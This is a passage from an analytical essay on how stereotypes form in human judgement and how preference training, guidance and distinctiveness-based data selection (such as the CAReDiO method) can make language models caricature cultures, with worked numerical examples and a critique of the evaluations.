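| Republicans | Evangelical | 34.3% | 41.6% |
| Republicans | Aged 65 or over | 21.3% | 39.1% |
| Republicans | Earning over $250,000 | 2.2% | 38.2% |

Ahler and Sood put the average overestimate at 342 per cent of the true share, or 157 per cent if high-earning Republicans are excluded. Hostility towards the other party explains only part of this, because Democrats also overestimated the Democratic groups, by 214 per cent compared with 306 per cent among Republicans.

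Ahler and Sood then tested three other explanations in an online experiment. To test whether people were expressing their feelings about a party, they offered a bonus for answers within five points of the truth, which made no difference. To test whether people were bad at percentages, they had respondents divide the whole party into shares that added up to 100, which reduced the typical error of 23 points by only about two. To test whether people didn't know how common the groups were in the country, they supplied those figures. The estimates went up, though a change from typed answers to sliders may explain some of the rise.

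None of this shows that distinctiveness caused the errors. Ahler and Sood chose groups that were already known as party stereotypes and didn't vary the comparison. People who followed political news most closely made the largest errors for seven of the eight groups. Availability would also explain this if the news keeps showing the same kinds of supporter.

### The trouble with small percentages

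The true shares in the table range from 2 to 36 per cent, but the average estimates all fall between 28 and 42 per cent. In *Quirks of cognition explain why we dramatically overestimate the size of minority groups*, Guay, Marghetis and colleagues (2025) attribute such errors to a general habit of estimation. In Kardosh and Sklar's summary of the theory (*The cognitive underpinnings of minority overestimation*, 2026), people who are unsure of a figure shift their answer towards the size they would expect a group to have, so they overestimate small groups.

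In YouGov polls, Americans guessed that 30 per cent of US adults were gay or lesbian, when the true figure was 3 per cent. Ahler and Sood's respondents gave almost the same figure for Democrats, guessing that 32 per cent were gay, lesbian or bisexual, so most of their error probably has little to do with Democrats. Weisberg, in *Muslims, Gays, and Vowels*, describes earlier work by three of the same researchers, which found no sign of errors specific to a topic beyond this general pattern.

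Such a habit can look like caricature while making the groups seem more alike. In the running example, 10 per cent of G and 2 per cent of not-G give answer C. Someone who averages each true figure with a guess of 40 per cent would estimate 25 and 21 per cent. The estimate for G alone gives g = 1.9, a severe exaggeration, but the believed gap between the groups is four points when the true gap is eight. Researchers have to ask about both groups to detect exaggeration of a difference.

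By that standard, the political surveys are better evidence than the party estimates, because their respondents did widen the gap. Ahler and Sood also have some evidence of this kind. Their respondents thought the stereotypical groups were more common in the relevant party than in the population. Those whose answers had to add up to 100 estimated that 45 per cent of Republicans were 65 or over (the truth was 21) and that 16 per cent were aged 18 to 39 (the truth was 33). Adjusting both estimates towards a single expected group size could not have raised the first that far and lowered the second.

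People may also overestimate rare things because they stand out. Kardosh and Sklar point to experiments in which 45 per cent of the faces on a screen were Black and people estimated more than 50 per cent. Estimates that drifted towards an expected size below 50 per cent couldn't produce that result. They think that both processes contribute. Gayet, Sahakian and colleagues (2022) note in *No evidence for social factors in the overestimation of individuals from minority groups* that people also overestimate a few blue marbles among red ones. They dispute that knowing which groups are minorities in society adds to the effect. Rarity could have contributed to the T-shirt result, because a colour that only one group wore was rarer in the picture as a whole. But extra attention to rare images can't easily explain why people who saw identical images answered differently about colour and size.

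### Accurate stereotypes

The psychologist Lee Jussim has argued for years that his field underrates ordinary people's knowledge of groups. Jussim (2018), in *Unasked Questions*, grants that some stereotypes are wrong but calls stereotype accuracy one of the largest and most replicable effects in social psychology. *Stereotype Accuracy is One of the Largest and Most Replicable Effects*, a summary of the evidence published by the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, counts more than 50 studies. According to an article in Nautilus, nearly all the correlations between people's beliefs and the facts exceed 0.5, a level that fewer than 5 per cent of effects in social psychology reach.

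A high correlation doesn't rule out exaggeration. If the real gaps between two groups on three traits are 2, 5 and 10 points, and someone believes they are 4, 10 and 20, the correlation is 1 even though each believed gap is twice the real one. This happened in the moral survey, where the true averages of the two sides accounted for 83 per cent of the variation in beliefs about conservatives and 92 per cent in beliefs about liberals, yet people exaggerated the difference by two thirds of a point.

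Studies that compare the size of believed differences with real ones give more mixed results. Bordalo and colleagues cite many that found roughly accurate beliefs about race and gender, including about incomes and academic ability. Others they cite found exaggeration or underestimation. Beliefs about gender and mathematics may be an exception to this accuracy. American men averaged 531 and women 499 on the mathematics section of the 2013 SAT, a college entrance test, and men were twice as likely to get a perfect score. In experiments, both sexes underestimate women's ability at simple mathematical tasks. The evidence of exaggeration is stronger for age and politics. The model predicts some exaggeration wherever one group scores systematically higher than another, so the accurate stereotypes are evidence that it is incomplete.

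Bian and Cimpian, replying to Jussim, object that percentages are the wrong thing to measure. They distinguish statistical beliefs from *generic* ones, which are about a category as a whole. People accept that "mosquitoes carry the West Nile virus", although fewer than 1 per cent do, and reject "books are paperbacks", although most are. So someone could know the right percentage and still hold the stereotype. Generic statements also mislead people who don't know the facts. In one study Bian and Cimpian cite, most participants who read an unfamiliar generic statement assumed that over 90 per cent of the category had the trait. In another, people's generic beliefs predicted what they expected of an unfamiliar individual better than their percentage estimates did. Accurate estimates therefore don't show that people use them when they meet someone, though this doesn't make the estimates less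 accurate.

### National character

Beliefs about cultures are the closest human parallel to what a culturally trained model learns, and they are also the stereotypes for which evidence of partial accuracy is hardest to find. Terracciano, Abdel-Khalek and colleagues (2005), in *National Character Does Not Reflect Mean Personality Trait Levels in 49 Cultures*, asked 3,989 people, mostly students, to rate the typical member of their own culture on 30 personality traits. They compared these ratings with personality tests in which 25,732 people from 30 cultures described themselves, and with tests in which observers described 11,479 people from 47 cultures.

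Averaged over many raters, each culture's ratings of its typical member were highly reliable, but they were almost unrelated to the test scores, with a median correlation across cultures of 0.04. Eleven of the correlations for individual traits were statistically significant, and five of those were negative. The believed differences between cultures were also far too large. On a scale where ten points is one standard deviation, German-speaking Swiss rated their typical compatriot 28 points more conscientious than Indonesians rated theirs. The widest gap between any two cultures in the observers' ratings was 8 points.

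Canadians and Americans had similar measured personalities (a correlation of 0.66), but their images of themselves tended to be opposite (−0.53). Terracciano and colleagues suggest that contrast with neighbouring countries may shape beliefs about national character. If so, people compare their group with another, as in the model of Bordalo and colleagues, but they invent a difference instead of exaggerating a real one.

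Comparing ratings across countries is risky, because a Swiss student may expect more of a "hard-working" person than a student elsewhere does. Terracciano and colleagues checked for this by subtracting each person's rating of the typical American from their rating of the typical compatriot. The adjusted ratings still barely matched measured personality. This correction works only if people everywhere see Americans in roughly the same way, and it doesn't adjust the personality tests.

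The tests have a similar problem. People who describe themselves or an acquaintance may compare that person with others in the same country, which would hide real differences between countries. Terracciano and colleagues reply that national averages do differ, that self-descriptions agree with observers' descriptions, and that both are related to other features of a culture, such as individualism. The agreement is weak evidence, since both kinds of description could rely on the same local standard. The link to other features is harder to dismiss, but it doesn't show that the tests measure every difference correctly. Gender stereotypes did match the measured differences in studies with the same test, perhaps partly because men and women in one country share a standard.

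The study covers insiders' beliefs about personality. Outsiders' beliefs could be more or less accurate, and so could beliefs about topics like religion or divorce, which values surveys measure more directly. But the finding is a reason not to assume that a cultural stereotype exaggerates a real difference.

### From human memory to a trained model

The experiments show that a comparison group can distort people's beliefs about a group they have seen in full. The political surveys are consistent with the same process outside the laboratory, but they can't establish it because researchers can't randomly assign Republicans a different rival party. Neither result transfers directly to language models, because the proposed cause is interference in human recall. Someone who has seen 15 blue numbers and 10 orange ones has to estimate the proportions from whichever examples come to mind. An ideal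 learner that could tell words from numbers would learn from the same images that 60 per cent of the numbers were blue, however many blue words were also in its training set. Training a real model on one group may well affect its answers about another, but we can't predict from experiments on people how much or in which direction.

A model can also exaggerate without any bias in recall if it learns from people who exaggerate or from examples chosen for their distinctiveness. Choosing examples this way could have a far larger effect than anything in these experiments. When only the girls wore green, people's estimate of the share of green shirts rose by two or three percentage points. If a developer kept only the green shirts as training data, their share of that data would be 100 per cent.

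## What selecting for distinctive traits does to a training distribution

A developer who keeps only the green shirts truncates the training data. Weaker selection still produces a stereotype, but a milder one. Suppose the developer has 1,000 answers from G to the question in the running example (600 A, 300 B and 100 C) and keeps each one with a probability proportional to its likelihood ratio, which is 0.88 for A, 1 for B and 5 for C. If the developer keeps every C, a fifth of the Bs and about 18 per cent of the As also remain. That leaves about 106 As, 60 Bs and 100 Cs, so C's share rises from 10 to 37.6 per cent, while A's falls from 60 to 39.8 per cent and B's from 30 to 22.6 per cent.

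These are exactly the shares that people believe under the smooth rule with θ = 1, because the developer and the rule do the same calculation. An ideal learner would reproduce these shares and answer C 37.6 per cent of the time. This result is derived rather than measured, but it assumes only that the language model learns the frequencies in its data. Unlike the people in Bordalo and colleagues' model, the language model has perfect recall, but its training data did not reflect the true shares.

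| How the developer selects answers from G | A | B | C | Matching stereotype rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps everything | 60% | 30% | 10% | None (true shares) |
| In proportion to the ratio | 39.8% | 22.6% | 37.6% | Smooth, θ = 1 |
| In proportion to the ratio squared | 14.3% | 9.2% | 76.5% | Smooth, θ = 2 |
| The most distinctive of 2 random answers | 36% | 45% | 19% | No exact match |
| The most distinctive of 10 random answers | 0.6% | 34.3% | 65.1% | Close to truncation |
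| Only the top-scoring answer | 0% | 0% | 100% | Truncation to one answer |

The rows with 2 and 10 random answers resemble a common way to build synthetic data. Yao and colleagues, for example, have a language model write several candidate answers to each question and keep the one with the highest score, which combines distinctiveness with other criteria. If the candidates were random answers from G and only distinctiveness counted, the share of C among the kept answers would equal the chance that at least one candidate was a C. Under these assumptions, writing more candidates strengthens the stereotype.

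### Preference training

A developer can also use the comparison group's answers as examples of what not to say. The usual method is *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), which *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced. DPO raises the probability of the preferred answer in each pair relative to the other, compared with a frozen copy of the starting model. A smaller value of a setting called β (beta) lets the model move further from that copy.

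Suppose the developer draws the preferred answer at random from G and the dispreferred one from not-G. The chance of drawing C from G and A from not-G is 0.10 × 0.68 = 0.068, and the chance of the reverse is 0.60 × 0.02 = 0.012. So C is the preferred answer in 85 per cent of the pairs that contain one A and one C, even though members of G give answer A six times as often as C.

*Differential Information* (Won, Lee and colleagues, 2025) derives the general rule. When preferred answers come from one distribution and dispreferred answers from another, an answer's likelihood ratio is its probability under the first distribution divided by its probability under the second. The odds that answer A beats answer B equal A's ratio divided by B's. Here that is 5 ÷ 0.88, or about 5.7, which matches odds of 85 to 15.

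DPO treats each answer as having a hidden score, called a reward, and assumes that the odds of one answer beating another are *e* raised to the difference between their rewards. The reward that fits these pairs is therefore the logarithm of the likelihood ratio, plus a constant that makes no difference. The standard solution in *Direct Preference Optimization* is that a fully trained model gives each answer a share proportional to

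starting share × *e*^(reward ÷ β).

Replacing the reward with the logarithm of the likelihood ratio gives

starting share × (likelihood ratio)^(1/β).

This is the smooth stereotype formula, with the starting model's share in place of the true share and 1/β in place of θ. The application to cultures is derived from these papers, none of which is about stereotypes.

Kim, Bae and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Optimization by Estimating the Ratio of the Data Distribution*, explicitly treat DPO as a way of estimating likelihood ratios. They prove a version of the result for pairs of answers, which is easy to check by hand. If the model starts out answering like not-G, its odds of C against A are 2 to 68. At β = 1, training multiplies these odds by the 5.67 in the preference data, which gives 1 to 6, the true odds for G. At β = 0.5, training multiplies the odds by 5.67 twice, and C becomes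 almost as common as A.

The result requires unlimited pairs, a model flexible enough to represent the solution, and training that continues until the loss stops falling. G, not-G and the starting model must each have some chance of producing every answer. Kim and colleagues note that real training often misses the optimum because models have limited capacity and optimisation is imperfect. Won and colleagues found that DPO converged to the distribution their theory predicted in simulations with models that only chose among a fixed set of classes.

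Large models can also depart from the formula in another way. *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) points out that training can lower the probability of both answers in a pair while still moving their ratio in the preferred direction. If there were only three possible answers, the lost probability would have to go to the third. In a model that writes freely, it could go to text that neither group would produce.

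### What happens when the pairs never disagree

The formula also fails when one kind of answer is always preferred. If a developer writes a single characteristic answer for each culture and always prefers the target culture's, the odds in the data are infinite. The loss then keeps falling as the model moves further in the preferred direction, until training ends or some other limit stops it.

*The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) shows how far this can go in an experiment with bold headings instead of cultural traits. A small Llama model normally averaged 5.9 headings per answer.

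| Training | Average headings on new prompts |
|---|---|
| None | 5.9 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning on answers with 3 headings | 4.4 |
| DPO, preferring 3 headings to 2 | 81.1 |
| DPO, preferring 2 headings to 3 | 1.1 |
| DPO, with 3 headings in both answers | 6.1 |

Ordinary fine-tuning moved the model towards the number of headings in its data. Preference training with DPO pushed it further in whichever direction the preferred answer differed from the rejected one, far past anything in the data, until nearly every word was a heading. A difference of one heading was enough to cause this, even though the model already used more headings than either answer. The size of the effect is weak evidence about cultures, because counting headings in a text differs from measuring the share of people who hold a view. But the experiment shows that preference training can exaggerate a contrast even when every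 preferred example is moderate.

### Correcting a default before overshooting it

The stereotype formula starts with the true shares for G, so any extra weight on G's distinctive traits makes the answers less accurate. But a model with a Western default starts somewhere else, and if it starts with the answers of not-G, it needs to give more weight to G's distinctive traits to be accurate. A power of exactly 1 produces the true shares, because multiplying not-G's share by the ratio of G's share to not-G's share gives G's share.

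| β | Power (1/β) | Starting from not-G (A/B/C, %) | Starting from the truth about G (A/B/C, %) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 64.9/30.5/4.5 | 51.8/27.6/20.6 |
| 1 | 1 | 60/30/10 | 39.8/22.6/37.6 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 39.8/22.6/37.6 | 14.3/9.2/76.5 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 0/0/100 | 0/0/100 |

A model that starts from not-G doesn't exaggerate anything until training has applied one full power of the ratio. After that, its error about C is still smaller than at the start until C passes the break-even point of 18 per cent, which by the formula happens when β falls below about 0.71. *Direct Preference Optimization* uses a β of 0.1 by default and 0.5 for one summarisation task. Both are low enough to cause a severe overshoot here if training reaches the optimum. Training often stops well short of the optimum, so these values don't show that real models end up anywhere near 100 per cent.

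A low β is dangerous when combined with a strong contrast between preferred and dispreferred answers. By the same formula, moving the model from 2 per cent C to exactly 10 per cent at β = 0.1 would require the two sets to be almost the same, with C making up 8.6 per cent of the dispreferred answers instead of 2 per cent. Won and colleagues solve a related problem, in which the preferred answers come from the starting model, and also find that the best dispreferred answers depend on β.

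Taking the dispreferred answers from the model itself, and replacing them after each round of training, might avoid the problem. *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models* (2024) proposes this method and proves that its update has the same form, with the current model as the comparison group. Once the model matches the target data, the likelihood ratios are all 1 and the update no longer changes the model.

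But whether the model gets there depends on the setting that corresponds to β. At 1, an ideal learner reaches the truth in one round and stays there. At 0.5, it goes from 2 per cent C to 37.6 per cent in the first round and, by the same formula, back to exactly 2 per cent in the second. Below 0.5, each fully trained round overshoots by more than the last. The paper recommends a higher value for stability as the model approaches the target.

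A similar argument applies to ordinary fine-tuning. An ideal learner ends up matching the shares in the selected data wherever it started, but a short training run may stop before it gets there. Suppose C makes up 37.6 per cent of the selected data, and the model starts at 2 per cent and moves towards that figure in a straight line. It gives C the right share after covering 22 per cent of the distance, and its error about C stays smaller than at the start until it has covered 45 per cent. A small amount of training on distorted data can therefore improve a badly calibrated model, although more training on the same data would make it worse.

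The case for correction is weaker when the comparison group differs from the model's default. Yao and colleagues want their data to separate closely related cultures such as China, Japan and Korea, but the default they want to correct is Western. Suppose G's true shares are 60 per cent A, 30 per cent B and 10 per cent C, and the model starts at 68, 30 and 2. If the developer takes the dispreferred answers from a neighbour of G whose shares are 30, 60 and 10, the ratios for G are 2, 0.5 and 1. With a power of 1, the model's answers become 89 per cent A, 10 per cent B and 1 per cent C. A goes from slightly too common to much too common, and C moves further from its true share, because training amplifies how G differs from its neighbour instead of correcting how the model differs from G.

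Even with the right comparison group, no single value of β suits every question. A value that corrects a Western answer on one topic will distort an answer that was already accurate on another. Where the model already exaggerates a cultural trait, as in the collectivist advice that Jeripity Venkata found models giving to Japanese users, it would make the exaggeration worse.

### The same tilt without training

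Developers can also amplify the effect of a condition, such as a caption, while a model generates its output. *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance* (2022) introduced *classifier-free guidance* for image models. The method compares the model's output with and without the condition and moves further in the direction of the difference. *Stay on topic with Classifier-Free Guidance* (2023) applies it to language models by running them with and without the prompt before choosing each word or part of a word.

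*Probability-Flow Distillation* (2026) gives the distribution that guidance aims for as

probability with the condition × (probability with the condition ÷ probability without it)^(γ − 1).

γ (gamma) is the strength of the guidance, and γ = 1 means no guidance. This is again the smooth stereotype formula, with θ = γ − 1. Suppose a model gives G's true shares when prompted to answer as a member of G, and not-G's shares otherwise. Guidance at γ = 2 would then produce 39.8, 22.6 and 37.6 per cent. *What does guidance do?* (2024) describes both extremes of this scale. At θ = −1 the condition has no effect, and as θ grows without limit the distribution is truncated to the answers that most strongly indicate the condition.

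Guidance at γ = 2, which makes an accurate model caricature G, can also correct a model that responds too weakly to the prompt. If the prompt moves the model only to 64.9, 30.5 and 4.5 per cent, as in the β = 2 row above, this setting brings it exactly to the true percentages.

The formula describes a guided language model exactly when the answer is one word. It is only approximate for longer text, because the model rescales its probabilities after every word. It is also approximate for image models that gradually remove noise. Pfrommer, Yuan and colleagues (2026) solve a simplified case exactly in *Understanding Mode Collapse in Diffusion Models under Classifier-Free Guidance*. They find that guidance magnifies the features of each cluster of images and concentrates the images around a single point, though only up to a limit. They observed both effects in large image models. Together, the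 effects resemble caricaturing a group while flattening the differences within it.

A simple safeguard is to ignore words that are unlikely even with the prompt. *A Closer Look at System Prompt Robustness* (2025) adds such a threshold to guidance, so that a word isn't chosen merely because it is strong evidence of the prompt. This works well in practice, according to the paper, but it wouldn't make a model calibrated about a minority. In the running example, a threshold above 10 per cent would remove C, and a lower one would leave it as inflated as before.

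### Choosing questions instead of answers

Developers can select for differences between cultures without changing how often each answer appears. Suppose they pick the survey questions on which G and not-G differ most, then train on all of G's answers to those questions. Every answer to a given question has the same chance of selection, so each keeps its original share. An ideal learner would still give 60, 30 and 10 per cent, however strictly the developers chose the questions. The shares would change if the developers favoured some answers to a question over others.

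Yao and colleagues both revise the questions and choose among the answers. Preference training also loses the protection because it contrasts the two groups within each question, so a developer could choose the questions at random and still skew the answers.

Question selection can mislead in another way if the model applies what it learned to questions outside the training set. Suppose that on the selected questions the odds of a traditional answer are four times as high in G as in not-G. The model could fit this data by learning G's odds for each question separately, or by learning to quadruple the odds of a traditional answer whenever someone asks about G. On a new question where 20 per cent of both groups give the traditional answer, quadrupling turns odds of 1 to 4 into even odds. The model would then estimate that half of G gives that answer, and wrongly predict a difference between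 the groups.

A model is more likely to learn a general rule that the groups differ if the selected questions resemble the unselected ones and the training set contains none on which the groups agree. Including some questions on which they agree would penalise that rule. A flexible model could then learn where the groups differ and where they don't, while a model that could only learn one rule for all questions would learn a smaller difference between the groups and understate the real ones.

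The bold-heading experiment is some evidence that preference training can spread a trait to new prompts. But all of its training answers used headings, and it didn't include a class of prompts where headings were inappropriate, so it can't show whether a model would confine cultural differences to the topics where they belong. To test that, researchers could train one model on questions where two cultures differ and another on a random set of questions of equal size, then test both on questions where the cultures agree.

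Selecting the questions with the largest gaps between groups also distorts the data more when the survey is small. If two groups were each really split 50 to 50 on 100 yes-or-no questions, and a survey sampled 100 people from each group, chance alone would typically produce a gap of nearly 20 percentage points on at least one question. A developer who selected the questions with the largest gaps and trained on the same responses would teach the model differences that were partly or wholly noise. Using half the respondents to choose the questions and the other half for training would avoid this.

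In open-ended writing, the choice of topics also affects how a culture is portrayed. A model trained only on accounts of G's unusual festivals and foods may bring them up too often when asked to describe an ordinary day there, even if every account is accurate.

### Ratios and differences

The likelihood ratio isn't the only way to score distinctiveness. A *difference score* is

prevalence in G − w × prevalence in not-G,

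where w sets how heavily to penalise answers that the comparison group shares. Yao and colleagues start from an objective of this form, which is meant to favour answers that are common in the target culture as well as distinctive of it. In the running example, whether it does so depends on w.

| w | Score for A | Score for B | Score for C | Top answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 30 | 10 | A |
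| 0.5 | 26 | 15 | 9 | A |
| 0.75 | 9 | 7.5 | 8.5 | A |
| 0.8 | 5.6 | 6 | 8.4 | C |
| 1 | −8 | 0 | 8 | C |

The top-scoring answer switches from A to C at w = 50 ÷ 66, or about 0.76. A developer who keeps only the top-scoring answer therefore gets a training set of only As below that value and only Cs above it. Neither set is calibrated, because the first flattens the group and the second is the full stereotype. A small change in w could move a model from one error to the other, and the critical value differs from question to question.

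Difference scores do have an advantage when a common answer also separates the groups. If only 40 per cent of not-G gave answer A and 2 per cent gave C, the ratios for G would be 1.5 and 5, so a ratio score would still select C. A difference score with w = 1 would select A, because A's gap of 20 points is larger than C's gap of 8. Difference scores also give little weight to very rare traits. Prevalences of 0.5 and 0.1 per cent have a ratio of 5 but differ by only 0.4 points.

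If w is small enough, the typical answer can also score highest for both of two similar groups, which can't happen with the ratio or the plain difference. At w = 0.5, A scores highest for both, with 26 points for G and 38 for not-G. Selecting A for both groups preserves the typical answer but teaches the model nothing about how the groups differ.

Using several comparison groups adds another complication, because Yao and colleagues' objective subtracts the average across those groups. If 10 per cent of people in one neighbouring culture give answer C and nobody in four others does, the average is 2 per cent. C then looks as distinctive as it does in the running example, even though it doesn't distinguish G from that neighbour.

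The true shares are rarely available for every question and culture, so Yao and colleagues use language models to estimate substitutes for both parts of the objective. The substitute for how central an answer is to a culture measures how much seeing the answer raises the probability of that culture. By Bayes' rule, this is the logarithm of the ratio of the answer's prevalence in the culture to its prevalence overall. With accurate estimates, this substitute would rank C above A, although it is meant to find what is central to G.

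## Experiments that fine-tune models on distinctive cultural data

CAReDiO, the method of Yao and colleagues, would therefore favour answer C if its scores worked exactly as their formulas describe. They released a first version covering five cultures in April 2025 and presented a heavily revised version covering 15 at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026. In both versions, language models write all the training examples and nobody samples answers from a real population, so whether the method teaches caricature depends partly on how those models portray each culture. Finding out requires measuring the models trained on these examples.

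### Why select for distinctiveness

Yao and colleagues justify the method with a distinction from anthropology. An *emic* view describes a culture as its members understand it, while an *etic* view uses an outside observer's categories, which make cultures comparable. In their conference slides, they associate the emic view with highly shared, central beliefs and the etic view with what sets one culture apart from others. They conclude that good training data should be both distinctive and "representative", by which they mean central to the culture.

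The etic view may not justify selecting only distinctive traits, because comparing two cultures also reveals what they have in common. If most Koreans and most Japanese people give the same answer to a question, an etic description of Korea should include that answer. Training data chosen to exclude such answers would show only how the cultures differ.

Their practical argument is stronger. Existing cultural data sets are large and repetitive, and a model learns little from an example it would already answer correctly. In the first version, 100 well-chosen examples per culture outperformed the other data sets on one test of written answers. The formulas for correcting a Western default suggest that examples that differ from what the model already says should change its answers fastest. However, these examples don't show how far the answers should change.

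### How CAReDiO scores an answer

Yao and colleagues estimate their objective with two scores, one for representativeness and one for distinctiveness. For a culture c, a question x and an answer y, the representativeness score is

log p(c | x, y) − log p(c | x),

which is the log probability of the culture after seeing the answer, minus the log probability before. By Bayes' rule, p(c | x, y) equals p(y | c, x) × p(c | x) ÷ p(y | x). Taking logarithms and subtracting log p(c | x) leaves

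log [p(y | c, x) ÷ p(y | x)].

This is the logarithm of a likelihood ratio, with all the cultures together as the comparison group.

If G is one of 15 cultures of equal size and the other 14 all answer like not-G, the overall prevalence of C is 2.5 per cent, so its ratio is 3.9 and its score is 1.37. The overall prevalence of A is 67.5 per cent, so its ratio is 0.89 and its score is −0.12.

Yao and colleagues prove that the score finds what is central to a culture, assuming that the candidate answers are about equally common overall. The denominator is then the same for every candidate, so the score ranks answers by their prevalence in the culture. This assumption may be reasonable for long written answers, since no two are alike. It fails for the views those answers express, and here A is nearly 27 times as common as C.

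### Simulated raters

In practice, Yao and colleagues use ratings from a language model rather than calculating these probabilities. The model plays 23 people for each culture: 15 ordinary citizens with demographic details taken from the World Values Survey, five experts on the culture, such as sociologists, and three foreign researchers who study many cultures. Each simulated person rates how representative an answer is on a scale from 1 to 5, and the method combines the ratings. Even if the ratings were accurate log ratios, averaging them would make the estimate steadier, but it still wouldn't measure prevalence.

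But a rating from 1 to 5 might not follow the formula. A model asked how "representative" an answer is might rate how typical it is, which would favour A. Or its ratings might track the likelihood ratio closely, as students' ratings did in Tenenbaum and Griffiths' experiments. Comparing the ratings with real prevalences would settle this, but Yao and colleagues don't report doing so.

They do test whether simulated people can identify a country's most common survey answers. With GPT-5 playing seven roles, a single role was right 58.6 per cent of the time on average, and the consensus of all seven was right 59.9 per cent of the time. In the seven countries for which they report agreement between roles, the average rate was 0.79 to 0.86. The use of a consensus comes from cultural consensus theory, which infers a group's shared beliefs from agreement among people who answer independently. Seven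 roles played by one model aren't independent, and their high agreement and modest accuracy suggest that they share many of their mistakes. For example, a stereotype of Poland in the model may affect the answers of all its simulated Poles.

### Distinctiveness and the rewriting loop

To score distinctiveness, a classifier estimates the probability that an answer does *not* come from any of the 14 other cultures. By default, it represents the answer's meaning as a list of numbers and compares this list with those for answers that models wrote for the other cultures. Yao and colleagues derive the score from a measure of how much several distributions differ. They also tested the classifier on 800 answers that native speakers had rated, and its accuracy was 91 to 95 per cent in each of four cultures. The score does not account for how many people in the target culture would give the answer,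 so only the other score helps prevent rare oddities.

The method then improves its questions and answers in turn:

1. A model writes questions on topics such as family duties, religion and work.
2. Playing members of the target culture, it writes several answers to each question. Yao and colleagues show it answers from other countries and tell it to emphasise points that are widely accepted in the culture, but also points that are "distinctive and unique" to it.
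3. The two scores, combined with adjustable weights, determine which answers are best.
4. A model rewrites the question to draw out the high-scoring points and avoid those "common across cultures", and the process repeats.

In the first version, Yao and colleagues suggest rewriting a question about how important family is, because people everywhere say that it is important. For collectivist cultures, they would instead ask how elders influence family decisions, and for individualist cultures, whether family members should be independent of each other. Each new question presupposes part of the expected answer. The rewriting also removes from the data the agreement that family matters, which is probably the most typical view in all of these cultures.

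The result is a data set called CARDSet. Its answers are about a paragraph long and usually describe a culture rather than one member's opinion. Unlike a survey, CARDSet doesn't record how many people gave each answer, so the earlier formulas can't predict how a model trained on it will answer a survey. The model's answers will depend on how it generalises from, for example, essays about Korea to multiple-choice questions asked of Koreans.

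Yao and colleagues point out that developers could use the other cultures' answers as dispreferred examples in DPO, a form of preference training that can push a model far beyond its training data. Their experiments used only ordinary fine-tuning, which carries less risk of overshooting. They also stopped training if a model's score on a general knowledge test fell by more than 10 per cent.

### Results for 15 cultures

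Yao and colleagues trained a separate model for each culture from each of four starting models. The table gives the average results for one of the four, Llama-3.1-8B. "Told the country" means the model had no extra training, only an instruction to answer as a chatbot that comes from the country and knows its culture well.

| Test | What it measures | Untrained | Told the country | Trained with CAReDiO |
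|---|---|---|---|---|
| CulturalBench, easy | Knowledge of customs, multiple choice | 68.8 | 68.8 | 71.4 |
| CulturalBench, hard | The same, with every option judged true or false | 36.8 | 38.6 | 40.0 |
| Prism | Cultural awareness of written answers, from 1 to 5 | 2.05 | 3.58 | 4.21 |
| GlobalOpinionQA | Picking a country's most common survey answer | 54.5 | 54.1 | 56.0 |
| World Values Survey | Closeness to a country's majority answer | 61.1 | 63.9 | 63.9 |
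| Average, with Prism rescaled to 100 | | 52.5 | 59.4 | 63.1 |

Training beat the instruction by 3.7 points on average, but more than two thirds of that gain came from Prism, and there was no gain on the World Values Survey. Results were similar for another starting model, Qwen2.5-7B. Its average score across the 14 countries tested on GlobalOpinionQA rose from 53.3 to 55.8 when it was told the country, and to 56.2 after training. Most of the improvement in survey answers therefore came from naming the country.

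Yao and colleagues report that GlobalOpinionQA scores rose for every culture compared with the untrained model. But in their country-by-country results for Qwen, agreement with the most common Korean answer fell from 54.2 to 52.5 per cent, and Indonesia's score fell by about a point. Both drops are small enough to be due to chance.

They also tested each score separately. The average was 58.05 for a model that was only told the country, 58.50 after training on data selected for distinctiveness alone, 59.43 for representativeness alone and 61.83 for both. On GlobalOpinionQA, selecting for distinctiveness alone gave 54.95, compared with 55.83 for the instruction without any training. This drop would be expected if distinctive data pulled the model away from common answers, but 0.9 points is weak evidence. Using both scores raised the average by more than the sum of their separate gains, which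 would be odd if both measured the same ratio. Perhaps the simulated raters do give some credit for being widely accepted, regardless of the formula.

### What top-answer accuracy misses

Scoring a model on whether it picks the most common answer can't detect the distortion in the running example. Selecting data in proportion to the likelihood ratio inflates C to 37.6 per cent of the data, but A remains the most common answer at 39.8 per cent. A model that learned these shares perfectly would choose A and get a perfect score, while attributing C to nearly four times as many members of G as hold it. The World Values Survey score has the same weakness, since it compares the model's single answer with the majority answer.

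The test does rule out the extreme case in which training makes distinctive minority views the models' first choice on many questions, because accuracy would then have dropped sharply, and it didn't. In the running example, C overtakes A when selection is only slightly stronger than in proportion to the ratio (at a θ of about 1.03). But a rare answer has to be highly distinctive to become the first choice, and training can exaggerate a view considerably without making it the first choice.

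### Ratings that reward cultural detail

The large gains come from Prism, a collection of real conversations between language models and people from 75 countries. Yao and colleagues kept questions on cultural topics where responses differ clearly between several cultures. GPT-4o then rated how culturally aware each model's answers were.

These ratings depend heavily on whether an answer mentions the culture. GPT-5 scored between 1.9 and 2.9 for every country when it answered normally, and between 4.3 and 5 when it was told the country, although its knowledge of the countries was the same both times. A good rating therefore shows that the model put cultural material in its answer, but not whether it put in too much.

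The original Llama model answered a question about trouble with a boss with general advice on communication. The answer from the model trained for South Korea included *jeong*, a feeling of emotional connection, and recommended informal gatherings such as "ddeokbokki nights", named after a dish of spicy rice cakes. The Chinese model's answer included face, harmony and *guanxi*, or personal connections. For a question about becoming more honest, the British model's answer recommended humour and "keeping it British", and the Chinese model's recommended Confucian principles. Most of these details are real features of the cultures, though the British phrase is doubtful. But the answers don't show how typical such associations are, such as how many Koreans would think of rice cakes when a friend complained about work.

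Yao and colleagues also hired three native annotators per country, who are in a much better position to spot a stereotype than GPT-4o. The annotators could give a rating of 1 out of 5 to answers that conflicted with the culture's mainstream values. According to their summary of the study, CARDSet beat the other data sets on both cultural accuracy and salience, meaning how important the subject is to the culture. This is good evidence that the examples aren't simply false.

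But the annotators' instructions made distinctiveness part of the definition of accuracy. Annotators had to give a 2 to an answer that was "culturally neutral" and lacked distinctive features, however many people in the country would agree with it. A 4 required core cultural characteristics, with details or examples. On this scale, the statement that honesty builds trust would score lower for accuracy than a paragraph about Confucius, even though nearly everyone in China would presumably agree with it.

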